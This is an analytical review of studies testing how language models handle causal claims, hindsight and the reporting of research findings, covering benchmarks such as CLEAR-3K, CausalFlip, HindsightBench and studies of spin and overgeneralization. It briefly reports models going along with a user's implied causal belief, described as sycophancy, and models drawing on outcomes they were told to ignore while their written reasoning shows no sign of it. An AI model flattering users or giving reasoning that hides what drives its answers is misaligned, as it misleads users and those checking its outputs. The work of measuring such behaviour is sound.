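A reason can be true and relevant without explaining the assertion it is paired with. Schools in some countries test this distinction with assertion-reason questions. For example, the assertion might be that the cerebellum coordinates movement, and the reason that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both statements are correct, but the second does not explain the first. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) collected 3,008 such questions from textbooks, examinations and websites, and asked 21 models whether the reason explained the assertion.

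The most informative questions are the 1,895 in which both statements are true. In 1,177 of these the reason explains the assertion, so a model that always says "yes" would be right 62% of the time. The researchers therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TP + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of real explanations that the model accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of non-explanations that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, guessing gives about 0, and a model that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87% of the real explanations and rejected 66% of the non-explanations, which gives roughly TP = 1,024, FN = 153, TN = 474 and FP = 244, and an MCC of 0.55. Four other models also scored 0.55, and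 no model scored higher.

Liu and colleagues conclude that small models reject too much and large ones accept too much. In the Llama 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters accepted only 12% of real explanations and rejected 87% of non-explanations, while the one with 70 billion accepted 85% and rejected 64%. Other families follow this pattern less closely, so size alone is a poor guide to which error a model will make. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters already accepted 90% of real explanations and rejected only 36% of non-explanations. Phi-4 rejected more non-explanations at 14 billion parameters than at 4 billion, without accepting fewer real explanations. Zhao and colleagues also describe a study in which models with up to 1.5 billion parameters were especially prone to reporting causal links that did not exist.

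The researchers also argue that models mistake similarity of meaning for explanation. When Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted a reason, the average similarity between the two statements was 0.580, compared with 0.547 when it correctly rejected one. But similarity is a legitimate clue, because real explanations in the dataset have an average similarity to their assertions of about 0.59, compared with about 0.55 for non-explanations. The pairs that misled the model may have been harder. Liu and colleagues also report significance tests for another model, Phi-4-14B, but these used simulated data that matched the measured averages, so they add little evidence.

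CLEAR-3K requires background knowledge rather than penalizing it, because its questions include no evidence. Many of the questions are not about causation. About a quarter come from mathematics, where a reason such as "the angles of a linear pair add up to 180°" justifies a conclusion without causing it. The results therefore better support the claim that models accept relevant-sounding reasons too easily than the claim that they misread causal evidence.

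Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, try to make similar wording actively misleading. They write pairs of questions about the same three events that have opposite answers:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.)
- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)

The monsoon is a confounder here. One question goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong. Other pairs reverse the answers to stop a model from learning that one form of question is always true. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during a city's budget week, but the budget week causes neither the practice nor the increase in speed. The full set also covers chains, in which one event affects another through a third, and colliders,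 in which two events separately affect a third.

The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on 1,000 questions of each type. They compared the original model with versions trained in three ways: on the answers alone, on short causal explanations followed by the answers, or on explanations that they gradually removed from the training target.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
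| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Explanations and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Explanations gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores after training on answers alone to reliance on similar wording. But a model that consistently copied the answer to the paired question would score close to 0%, and this one scored 52% to 66%. The training apparently taught it little, but the similar wording did not mislead it as systematically as intended. The gains from explanations are also hard to interpret, because an explanation in the training set might practically answer the paired question in the test set. For example, it might point out that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams and that the monsoon connects the two.

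Another experiment provides better evidence that wording matters. The researchers inserted the same irrelevant passage before every explanation in the training data. Average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for the model trained on full explanations and by 9 points for the model whose explanations they had gradually removed. As in CLEAR-3K, the questions supply no evidence, so a model must rely on prior knowledge of monsoons and umbrellas. CausalFlip therefore tests whether wording interferes with the use of that knowledge, and its results cover only two models with about 3 billion parameters each.

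### Knowing the rule without applying it

A model may accept a bad causal claim because it hasn't learned the relevant rule, or because it has learned the rule but fails to use it. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested six models for both problems. One of their items describes a trial in which 8 of 20 wounds (40%) had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine. Everyone in this single-arm trial received the drug, so nobody can tell how many of the wounds would have healed without it. The models had to decide whether the result entailed, contradicted or left open the statement that the drug speeds up healing.

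Separately, the models judged whether it was true that the result "does not prove" the drug effective because there was no comparison group, and whether it was true that the result did prove it. Every model except the small Llama 3.2 got at least 95% of these judgments right. On the trial items, however, average accuracy was just under 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored between 72% and 77%, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o scored 24% when asked to reason step by step and 32% when asked directly. Given the wound trial, one response noted the missing control group and left the question open, while another took the 40% as support for faster healing.

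The exact scores are unreliable. Each type of reasoning had only ten items, although the models answered each item ten times. The correct label for these items is also "contradiction" in the published template but "neutral" in the discussion. If the researchers marked the answers by the template, they would have marked a model wrong for rightly leaving the question open. The responses that Jullien and colleagues quote still clearly show a model inferring efficacy from a trial that cannot establish it.

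It is also unclear how much the models knew. The true-or-false statement mentioned the missing comparison group, so a model only had to recognize a good objection, while on the trial items it had to think of the objection itself. Models in the CausalPitfalls test did much worse when the question stopped naming the confounder, and the same difference in difficulty could explain much of the gap here. Still, someone who asks a chatbot whether a treatment works needs it to think of the objection itself.

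Background knowledge could sometimes justify a causal conclusion from a single-arm trial. If wounds of this kind almost never healed within two weeks without treatment, a 40% healing rate would be strong evidence that the drug worked, because that knowledge would supply the missing comparison. The responses that Jullien and colleagues quote contain no such argument. When a model gave the right label, its reason was often that 40% was too low to be clinically meaningful. A tester who checked only the label would count that answer as correct, but the same reasoning would probably have led to the conclusion that the drug worked if 80% of the wounds had healed.

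## Experiments on hindsight in language models

Hindsight experiments test whether a model that knows how events ended overstates how likely that ending was. The tests described so far check only whether a model accepts causal claims that the evidence doesn't support. In some hindsight experiments, the tester states the outcome in the prompt and checks whether the model's probability estimate rises. In others, the model learned the outcome in training, and the tester checks whether it can answer as if it hadn't. A model could pass both kinds of test and still write explanations that make the outcome sound inevitable, so those explanations should be tested separately.

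### Telling a model how a situation ended

An early large test of hindsight formed part of a wider survey. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases using 30,000 decision problems set in companies. For each bias they wrote two nearly identical versions of a problem, differing in the detail that should trigger the bias, and gave them to the model in separate calls. They found every one of the 30 biases in at least some models. They scored all the biases with one formula, in which *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances of the two answers from a reference value and *k* is a constant:

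score = *k* × (|*d*₁| − |*d*₂|) / max(|*d*₁|, |*d*₂|)

If the reference value is zero, a rise from 10% to 20% gets the same score as a rise from 40% to 80%. The formula makes scores comparable across 30 biases, but they can't be compared directly with the percentage-point shifts that Fischhoff measured in people.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests current models with a design closer to Fischhoff's. It uses 90 short everyday situations from a public collection, each with two possible outcomes. To give an invented example, a cyclist leaves her bike unlocked outside a shop, and either someone steals it or she finds it where she left it. Jhang asked the model each question in a fresh conversation, under one of four conditions.

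| Condition | What the model reads | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The situation | How likely the outcome is |
| Disclosure with an instruction to ignore | The situation, the outcome and a request to set the outcome aside | How likely the outcome would have seemed from the situation alone |
| Disclosure without that instruction | The situation and the outcome | The same |
| Confirmation | The situation and the outcome | How likely the outcome is, in the words of the foresight question |

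The main measure compares the first two conditions. If F₁ and F₂ are the foresight estimates for the two outcomes, and H₁ and H₂ are the estimates for the same outcomes after the tester has disclosed them and asked the model to ignore them, then

*b* = ½ × [(H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂)]

Suppose a model gives theft a 15% probability and a safe return 80% in foresight, then 14% and 77% after disclosure. Its *b* is ½ × (−1 − 3) = −2 percentage points, whereas hindsight bias would make *b* positive. A positive *b* couldn't be explained as reasonable learning from the outcome, because the model is asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone.

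Jhang predicted that models would rate an outcome as more likely after learning that it had happened, which would make *b* positive. Jhang tested this in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini run at both a low and a high reasoning setting. In all four configurations *b* was negative, meaning that the models rated the outcome as slightly less likely. The upper confidence bounds were −1.23 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −1.84 for Sonnet, and −0.29 and −2.42 for Gemini at the low and high settings, so the average shifts were probably somewhat further below zero.

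One possible reason is that a model told to "set this outcome aside" overcorrects and lowers its estimate of the outcome's likelihood too far. Jhang mentions other possibilities, including the wording of the question and noise in the foresight estimates, and does not choose between them. Reversals also occur in people. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable after learning it than they had beforehand, even though their memories of their own expectations shifted towards it.

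Without the instruction to ignore the outcome, Sonnet's estimates were 3.93 points higher than with it, and those of Gemini at the high setting were 0.85 points higher. Sonnet's *b* was probably below −1.84, so its estimates without the instruction were probably no more than about 2 points above foresight. The same calculation puts Gemini's estimates about 1.6 points below foresight. Fischhoff's students shifted by 10.8 points on average, so the models showed little or none of the human bias on these items.

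The confirmation condition keeps testers from mistaking comprehension for hindsight bias. A model that has just read that someone stole the bike should put the probability of theft close to 100%. Answers in this condition also depended on the format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, grew by 10.68 points, while Sonnet's shrank by 4.19. The five-estimate format also raised *b* by 4.53 points in Gemini at the high setting. A change of format can therefore affect answers more than the outcome does, so a tester has to keep the format the same in every condition.

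### Why longer cases may give a different result

Jhang's items are probably too short to rule out hindsight bias in explanations of history or accidents. According to the causal model theory described earlier, people overestimate how likely an outcome was because they look for facts that fit it and give those facts extra weight. Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkha war included facts favouring each side. A sentence about an unlocked bike contains almost nothing to reinterpret, and the models only had to give a probability, so they didn't need to work out why the theft happened. The items have also been public for years, and a model that saw them in training may have learned fixed answers to them.

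In 2026 Matsuura and colleagues studied how seeing later data affects models' judgments about clinical timelines, and Jhang describes their results as shifts consistent with hindsight. Such shifts are not necessarily errors, because a later entry in the record can reveal something that was already true of the patient. For example, a tumour found by a scan on the fifth day was almost certainly there on the first.

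In real cases, the outcome can also shape the evidence before a model reads it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, examined tests in which a model diagnoses a patient from a summary of a real hospital record. These records are usually written after the diagnosis is known. For each of 1,053 emergency admissions, they gave four small open models different descriptions of the patient and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

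| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct with diagnostic terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from arrival, with earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary in the style of existing tests | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diseases lowered every score but left the gaps almost unchanged. The remaining clues included words such as "melena", a term for the black stools that bleeding in the gut can cause. Writing style explains little of the difference, since rewriting the arrival notes as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. In a repeat with 1,091 other patients, the summaries gave an advantage of 11.1 points and the discharge histories gave an advantage of 18.1 points.

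Not all of this advantage is hindsight. The arrival notes lacked the account of the illness that a doctor would have taken at the bedside, and a patient might well have mentioned black stools. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of hindsight. Even so, removing the ending from a finished account doesn't turn it into a foresight condition, because the writer may have chosen the other details with the ending in mind.

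Another medical study, *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), shows how much that choice of details can matter, though it uses "hindsight" in a different sense. In the hindsight condition, a model reads the full case except the diagnosis and picks out the most useful facts. In the foresight condition, it has to request facts one at a time. Neither condition discloses the diagnosis, so the study does not measure hindsight bias. Of 181 cases that the model could solve with complete information, it diagnosed 33.1% correctly after three requests and 73.5% from the three facts it had picked in retrospect.

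Some requests produced nothing new, so three requests yielded about two facts on average. When Ling limited the retrospective selection to the same number of facts, accuracy was still 63.0%. A reader who sees only those facts will naturally think the diagnosis was easy, although the same model usually failed to find them while the case was unfolding. The author of a discharge summary makes a similar selection but already knows the answer.

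### Asking a model to forget what it learned

The outcome of a famous event, such as a bank failure, is already in a language model's stored knowledge, so leaving it out of the prompt doesn't hide it. A tester can only tell the model to answer as of an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The answers to 201 questions became known before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen them. The other 276 questions were resolved too late for any model to have learned the answers.

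The researchers measured the forecasts with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happened scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, apparently without any instruction about dates. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 closed 48% of the gap between old and new questions. The remaining 52%, or about 0.07, suggests they were still using outcomes they had been told to ignore.

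The newer questions might have been harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus did only slightly worse on them, scoring 0.243 compared with 0.232 on the older ones, but this doesn't fully settle how much harder they were for the models. The people forecast each question when it opened, while the models had to imagine themselves in January 2023 for both sets. Events in 2025 are harder to foresee from that date than events in 2023, even for a forecaster who doesn't know what happened in either year.

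A second comparison by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. It tested two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen in training, so DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions probably came from having the answers in its training data.

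The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models find it harder to suppress knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections. If so, a request to forget is least reliable for the events that people most often ask chatbots to explain.

Reading a model's reasoning was a poor way to detect the leak. When asked to reason step by step, the models designed for long reasoning avoided mentioning later facts in 98.8% of their answers, compared with 98.2% for the others. Yet the long-reasoning models had the larger gap between old and new questions, 0.097 against 0.067. The leak was occasionally obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It answered 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, information it should not have had.

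More often, the answer looked like a proper forecast. A Gemini model put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of reasoning rationalizes a known outcome. That may be so, but a sensible forecaster who knew nothing about 2023 could have given the same answer for the same reason. Only the pattern across many questions shows that the models used information about the outcomes.

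Jhang's models, by contrast, had no trouble setting an outcome aside, possibly because the task was different. Jhang's prompt states the outcome in a single sentence, so it is clear exactly what the model should ignore. A model trained on text from 2023 has absorbed the outcome along with thousands of later articles that take it for granted, and no instruction can identify them all. The nine models are also older than the four configurations in which Jhang tested *b*.

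### When a date outweighs the data

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, looks at what a bare date adds to a model's judgment. The test covers 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026. For each month, a model receives US economic figures as they stood at the time and writes eight ideas for trades, each predicting a rise or a fall. Jia gives the figures to the model in four versions:

- with the true date and other context from the period
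- with the true date only
- with no date
- with a false date, 66 months away from the true one

The test measures how much more often a model predicts falls in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008 and March 2020, than in 36 calm ones. If a model relied only on the figures, adding the date would not change this gap. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, adding the date widened the gap by 19.3 percentage points.

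False dates had an even larger effect in some models. When Jia labelled figures from another month as October 2008, models tended to predict the falls associated with October 2008. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between forecasts for crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by the false dates than by the true ones. The model's forecasts depended more on the story associated with a date than on the figures it was given.

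It is less clear that the story came from hindsight. An analyst in October 2008 would have read about the collapse of Lehman Brothers and expected further falls without knowing the future. The economic figures leave out that news, and the date may simply supply it. Jia accepts that the effect doesn't necessarily mean a model is recalling what happened next. In the four models examined for this, the effect was not generally stronger in months whose outcomes the model could recall. It was concentrated in months that the model also associated with a crisis.

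Among the 15 models tested, the date had a clear effect in all six from 2026 and in four of five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Size doesn't seem to explain this, because a small 2026 model showed the effect and a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters did not. Newer models also have more recent training text, which could explain the results at least as well as a change in training methods. Some of the estimates are fragile. Running Qwen3.6-27B at a different numerical precision reduced its effect from 19.3 points to 5.6, with a confidence interval that included zero.

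HindsightBench also estimates when each model's knowledge ends, which testers need to know to find events that a model can't have seen. Jia repeatedly asked the models how the market had moved after a given date and looked for the month when they stopped recalling an answer. In the 12 models where this worked, that month ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. In five of the seven models with an official date, recall ended three to eight months before it, so a tester can usually rely on the official date for those models. But GPT-5.4 mini's recall lasted a month past its official date. A single starting date for all models would also treat some events as unseen even though several models recall them.

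### Withholding information instead of asking a model to ignore it

A tester who controls the prompt can simply leave information out instead of asking a model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches for race and gender, rather than outcomes, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender. Another version mentioned neither, to show what the model would decide without that information.

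The table gives the average distance, in logits, between a model's answers to the full and blinded versions. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no".

| Instruction with the full version | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Judge only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

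Every instruction moved the answers further from those the model gave when it actually lacked the information. The usual request in hindsight experiments, to imagine not knowing, moved them furthest. Logits exaggerate some of these differences, because a move from 99% to 99.99% counts as 4.6 logits but would never change a decision. The instructions did help somewhat, mostly reducing the average advantage of one group over another, but they did not make the models behave as if they lacked the information.

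Christian and Mazor then let the models query a fresh copy of themselves that could not see the original conversation. The models did so in at most 35% of cases, even when the instructions gave them a reason to. When the researchers supplied the blinded copy's answer directly, both models mostly adopted it, and their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than with any other method.

The method worked less well in 60 disputes where the models had to choose between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A model that can overrule its blinded copy may reintroduce the bias, so testers measuring bias should record the blinded copy's answer rather than the model's final answer.

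Nobody has yet tested self-blinding on outcomes, and both models are old. The results do offer a possible explanation for Jhang's negative shifts, since asking a model to disregard information can push its answer past the one it would have given without that information. They also support using a separate conversation as the foresight condition in any hindsight test. This works when the outcome appears only in the prompt. If a model learned about the 2008 crash in training, a fresh copy still has that information, so redacting the prompt won't produce the forecast it would have made in 2007. To get a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome, a tester needs invented cases or events more recent than the training data.

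### Inevitability in the explanations models write

No published study appears to have measured how inevitable language models make outcomes seem in their explanations. Jhang collected probabilities, and Jia scored only whether each prediction was for a rise or a fall. Li and colleagues had the models' reasoning checked for contradictions and for facts from after the cutoff date, but a model can pass that check while describing a result as bound to happen.

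Testing a model's probability estimates for hindsight doesn't show whether its written explanations are also affected. Li and colleagues found that models could write reasoning free of later facts while their forecasts drew on those facts. The reverse is equally possible. A model might estimate that a bank had a 30% chance of failing and then, when asked why it failed, write three paragraphs in which every event leads towards collapse. Most users ask only for the explanation, so they would not see the estimate.

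Counting words like "inevitably" or "doomed" would not be enough to measure hindsight in a model's explanations. An explanation can make a bank's failure look certain without such words by leaving out a rescue offer that nearly succeeded. Strong wording can also be accurate, because some banks were almost certain to fail. Von der Beck's experiment with an invented Spanish dam suggests a way to avoid both problems. Researchers could have a model write articles from the same news items, with and without the dam's collapse. Any systematic difference between the two sets of articles would come from the information about the collapse. Because the dam never existed, its collapse could not be part of the model's stored knowledge.

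## Headlines and summaries of research

Several teams have studied how language models report research findings. In these tests, the user asks for a headline or a summary without asking whether the study shows causation, so the model has to consider that unprompted. The tests cover several ways of overstating a result, only some of which involve causation.

### From "linked to" to "reduces"

Suppose researchers survey 2,000 retired people in one town and find that 10% of those who garden report depression, compared with 15% of those who don't. A journalist who writes that gardening "is linked to" less depression reports the association correctly. Writing that gardening "reduces" depression would be a causal claim, which the survey can't support because depression may cause people to give up gardening.

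The journalist can also go wrong by applying the result to people the researchers never studied. The two errors can occur separately or together:

| Headline | Claims a cause | Goes beyond the people studied |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening was linked to less depression among retired people in one town | No | No |
| Gardening reduced depression among retired people in one town | Yes | No |
| Gardening is linked to less depression | No | Yes |
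| Gardening reduces depression | Yes | Yes |

Better evidence that gardening reduces depression may not show that the effect is general, and the reverse is also true. If the researchers had drawn lots to decide who gardened and still found less depression among the gardeners, they could say that gardening reduced depression in this town, but not that it does so everywhere. A survey of a random sample of all adults could show that gardeners in general report less depression, but it wouldn't show that gardening is the reason.

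Medical researchers count both errors as "spin", their term for presenting results misleadingly. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) follows an earlier classification that treats unjustified causal language as faulty interpretation and unjustified generalization as faulty extrapolation. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes software that drafts medical reviews and checks its own text for the two errors separately. It would flag "Smoking caused increased mortality" if the source is a cohort study, which follows people without assigning them to smoke. Smoking does increase mortality, but researchers know this from many kinds of evidence together. A tester therefore has to decide whether to judge a sentence by the study it describes or by everything known about the subject.

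### Headlines about absurd correlations

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, tested whether models turn associations into causes when they write headlines. They collected 100 abstracts about correlations from a website called Spurious Correlations, which pairs statistics that rise and fall together but have no plausible causal connection. They told GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as journalists and write a headline for each abstract. Three of the researchers then sorted the headlines into four types:

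- correlational, such as "Math Degrees and Dollar Store Searches: A Surprising Link Revealed!"
- conditional causal, which adds a word of doubt to a causal verb, as in "Taylor Swift's Popularity May Be Driving Up Fossil Fuel Use"
- direct causal, such as "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power"
- no claim, which mentions the two subjects without relating them

GPT-4o-Mini framed the correlation as causal in 35% of its headlines and Gemini in 34%. Claude had the lowest rate, close to the 22% an earlier study found in human-written press releases. Carro and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,000 abstracts and added a second role, a senior researcher announcing the findings on a university website. The table shows the share of headlines that contained a direct or conditional causal claim.

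| Model | As a journalist | As a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |

Some of the abstracts warned that "correlation does not imply causation". In the journalist's role, GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines slightly more often for these abstracts than for those that used causal language. Claude, by contrast, wrote correlational headlines for 85.7% of the abstracts with the warning but only 71.7% of those with causal language, so some of its causal headlines may have repeated a claim already in the source.

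In another version of the original test, the prompt implied that the user believed the abstract showed a causal relationship. All three models then wrote more headlines that falsely claimed causation. GPT-4o-Mini's rate rose most, by 17%, while Claude's stayed below the other two models' rates in the original test. Carro and colleagues interpret the rise as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. The models could also have been following an implied request, since a journalist who describes a finding as causal seems to be asking for a causal headline.

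The headlines are weaker evidence of the models' causal judgments. A headline about a meme blowing up Fiji's wind power is probably a joke, and few readers would take it literally. The models' wording also didn't match their judgments. In the same team's contingency tasks, Gemini rated ineffective treatments lower than Claude did, yet it wrote more causal headlines.

The comparison with people is also loose, because press officers write about real research, where a causal reading is often believable. Testing only absurd correlations leaves out the most dangerous case, in which a plausible story makes "reduces" seem natural. Because none of the abstracts supported a causal claim, a model that always wrote "linked to" would have got a perfect score, even if it would have used the same phrase for a large randomized trial.

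### Conclusions broader than the study

A much larger study measured how far models extend a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by 10 models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
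- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

They then compared the summaries with the originals. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one after each of three requests.

| Model | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
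| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The study's best-known result, obtained by subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already generalized, is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models overgeneralized least, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

Asking for accuracy usually made the summaries worse. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple request. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. A simpler possibility is that the instruction, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", didn't mention scope or tense, so a model could follow it carefully and still change "was" to "is" without treating that as an inaccuracy.

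The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles, all medical, with summaries by specialists in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists'. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that people writing publicity for a university might not have done as well as the specialists.

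None of these figures measures how often models make false causal claims. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with fewer. That change of tense counts as an overgeneralization, although the sentence still claims only an association. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a causal claim. They did not count how often that happened.

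A generalized conclusion may be justified. If a drug worked in several large trials, a doctor can reasonably say that it works. The researchers checked the summaries against the original text and did not judge whether the broader statements were true, so a rate of 73% doesn't mean that 73% of the summaries were wrong. Recommendations are the type of generalization most closely tied to causation, since advising people to adopt a diet makes sense only if the diet would change their health. In the older models, for which the study gives a breakdown, changes to a recommendation were much rarer than changes of tense or the loss of a quantity.

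### Spin in reports of cancer trials

The report of a randomized trial can still be misleading. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that made a treatment sound beneficial although it had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten each abstract to remove this spin. In one trial, the original authors concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as" the comparison drug, while the rewritten version said that it "was not more effective". Because the trials were randomized, the problem is an exaggerated benefit rather than an association mistaken for a cause.

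Yun and colleagues asked 22 models how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average. In the earlier study, it had raised the ratings of clinicians and cancer researchers by only 0.71.

Many of the models could recognize spin when asked about it. On average, they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were more affected by spin than the experts were. Similarly, the models described earlier that could recognize the flaw in a single-arm trial often drew the faulty conclusion anyway.

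The 22 models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, suitable for a ten-year-old. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. They gave higher ratings when the summary came from a spun abstract, by an average of 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. The summaries therefore kept the spin, at least as measured by other models' ratings. No people rated the summaries, and Yun and colleagues could not say whether the models had added spin of their own.

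They tried three remedies, first on the cancer abstracts and then on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions for the second set. The table shows how many points spin added to the rating of benefit.

| Prompt | Cancer abstracts | Other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| The researchers tell the model whether the abstract contains spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
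| The model receives its own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The model checks for spin and then rates, in one prompt | 1.14 | Some reduction |

Checking for spin before rating worked best on the cancer abstracts, but less well on the others. A smaller difference between ratings with and without spin isn't always an improvement, since a model that rated every treatment 5 would show no effect of spin. In one example, GPT-4o Mini rated a screening method 7 with spin and 3 without. When it checked for spin first, the ratings were 4 and 2, so most of the change was the desired one, a lower rating for the spun version.

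That example also shows a limit of the design, because the two abstracts differ in evidence as well as wording. As quoted in the paper, the spun abstract gives detection rates for a subgroup of women, 14.4% with the new method and 11.4% without it (one-sided p = 0.035). The neutral version gives the overall rates, 21.8% and 19.9% (p = 0.143). A reader might reasonably rate the two differently. The experts read the same kinds of pairs and changed their ratings much less, so the difference in evidence probably doesn't explain the models' larger shift. But to isolate the effect of the story, a tester would have to keep every number the same and change only the wording.

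### Certainty in newer models

The models in these three studies are now old. The closest test of newer ones is probably *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether models change how certain a finding sounds. The models rewrote 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version of each finding sounded more certain.

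| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 69.5% |

Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards greater certainty. This fits Gemini well, but GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as more certain. By the same measure, human-written news reports on these findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases. The comparison is rough because the human writers had other aims and more context. Judgments of certainty are also subjective, and the 129 people who checked a sample agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini still matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

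How certain a claim sounds is separate from whether it is causal. Changing "gardening may reduce depression" to "gardening reduces depression" makes a causal claim more certain, while changing "is clearly linked to" to "may reduce" introduces a causal claim but sounds less certain. The results therefore show that newer models still alter the strength of findings, but they do not show how often the models present associations as causal.

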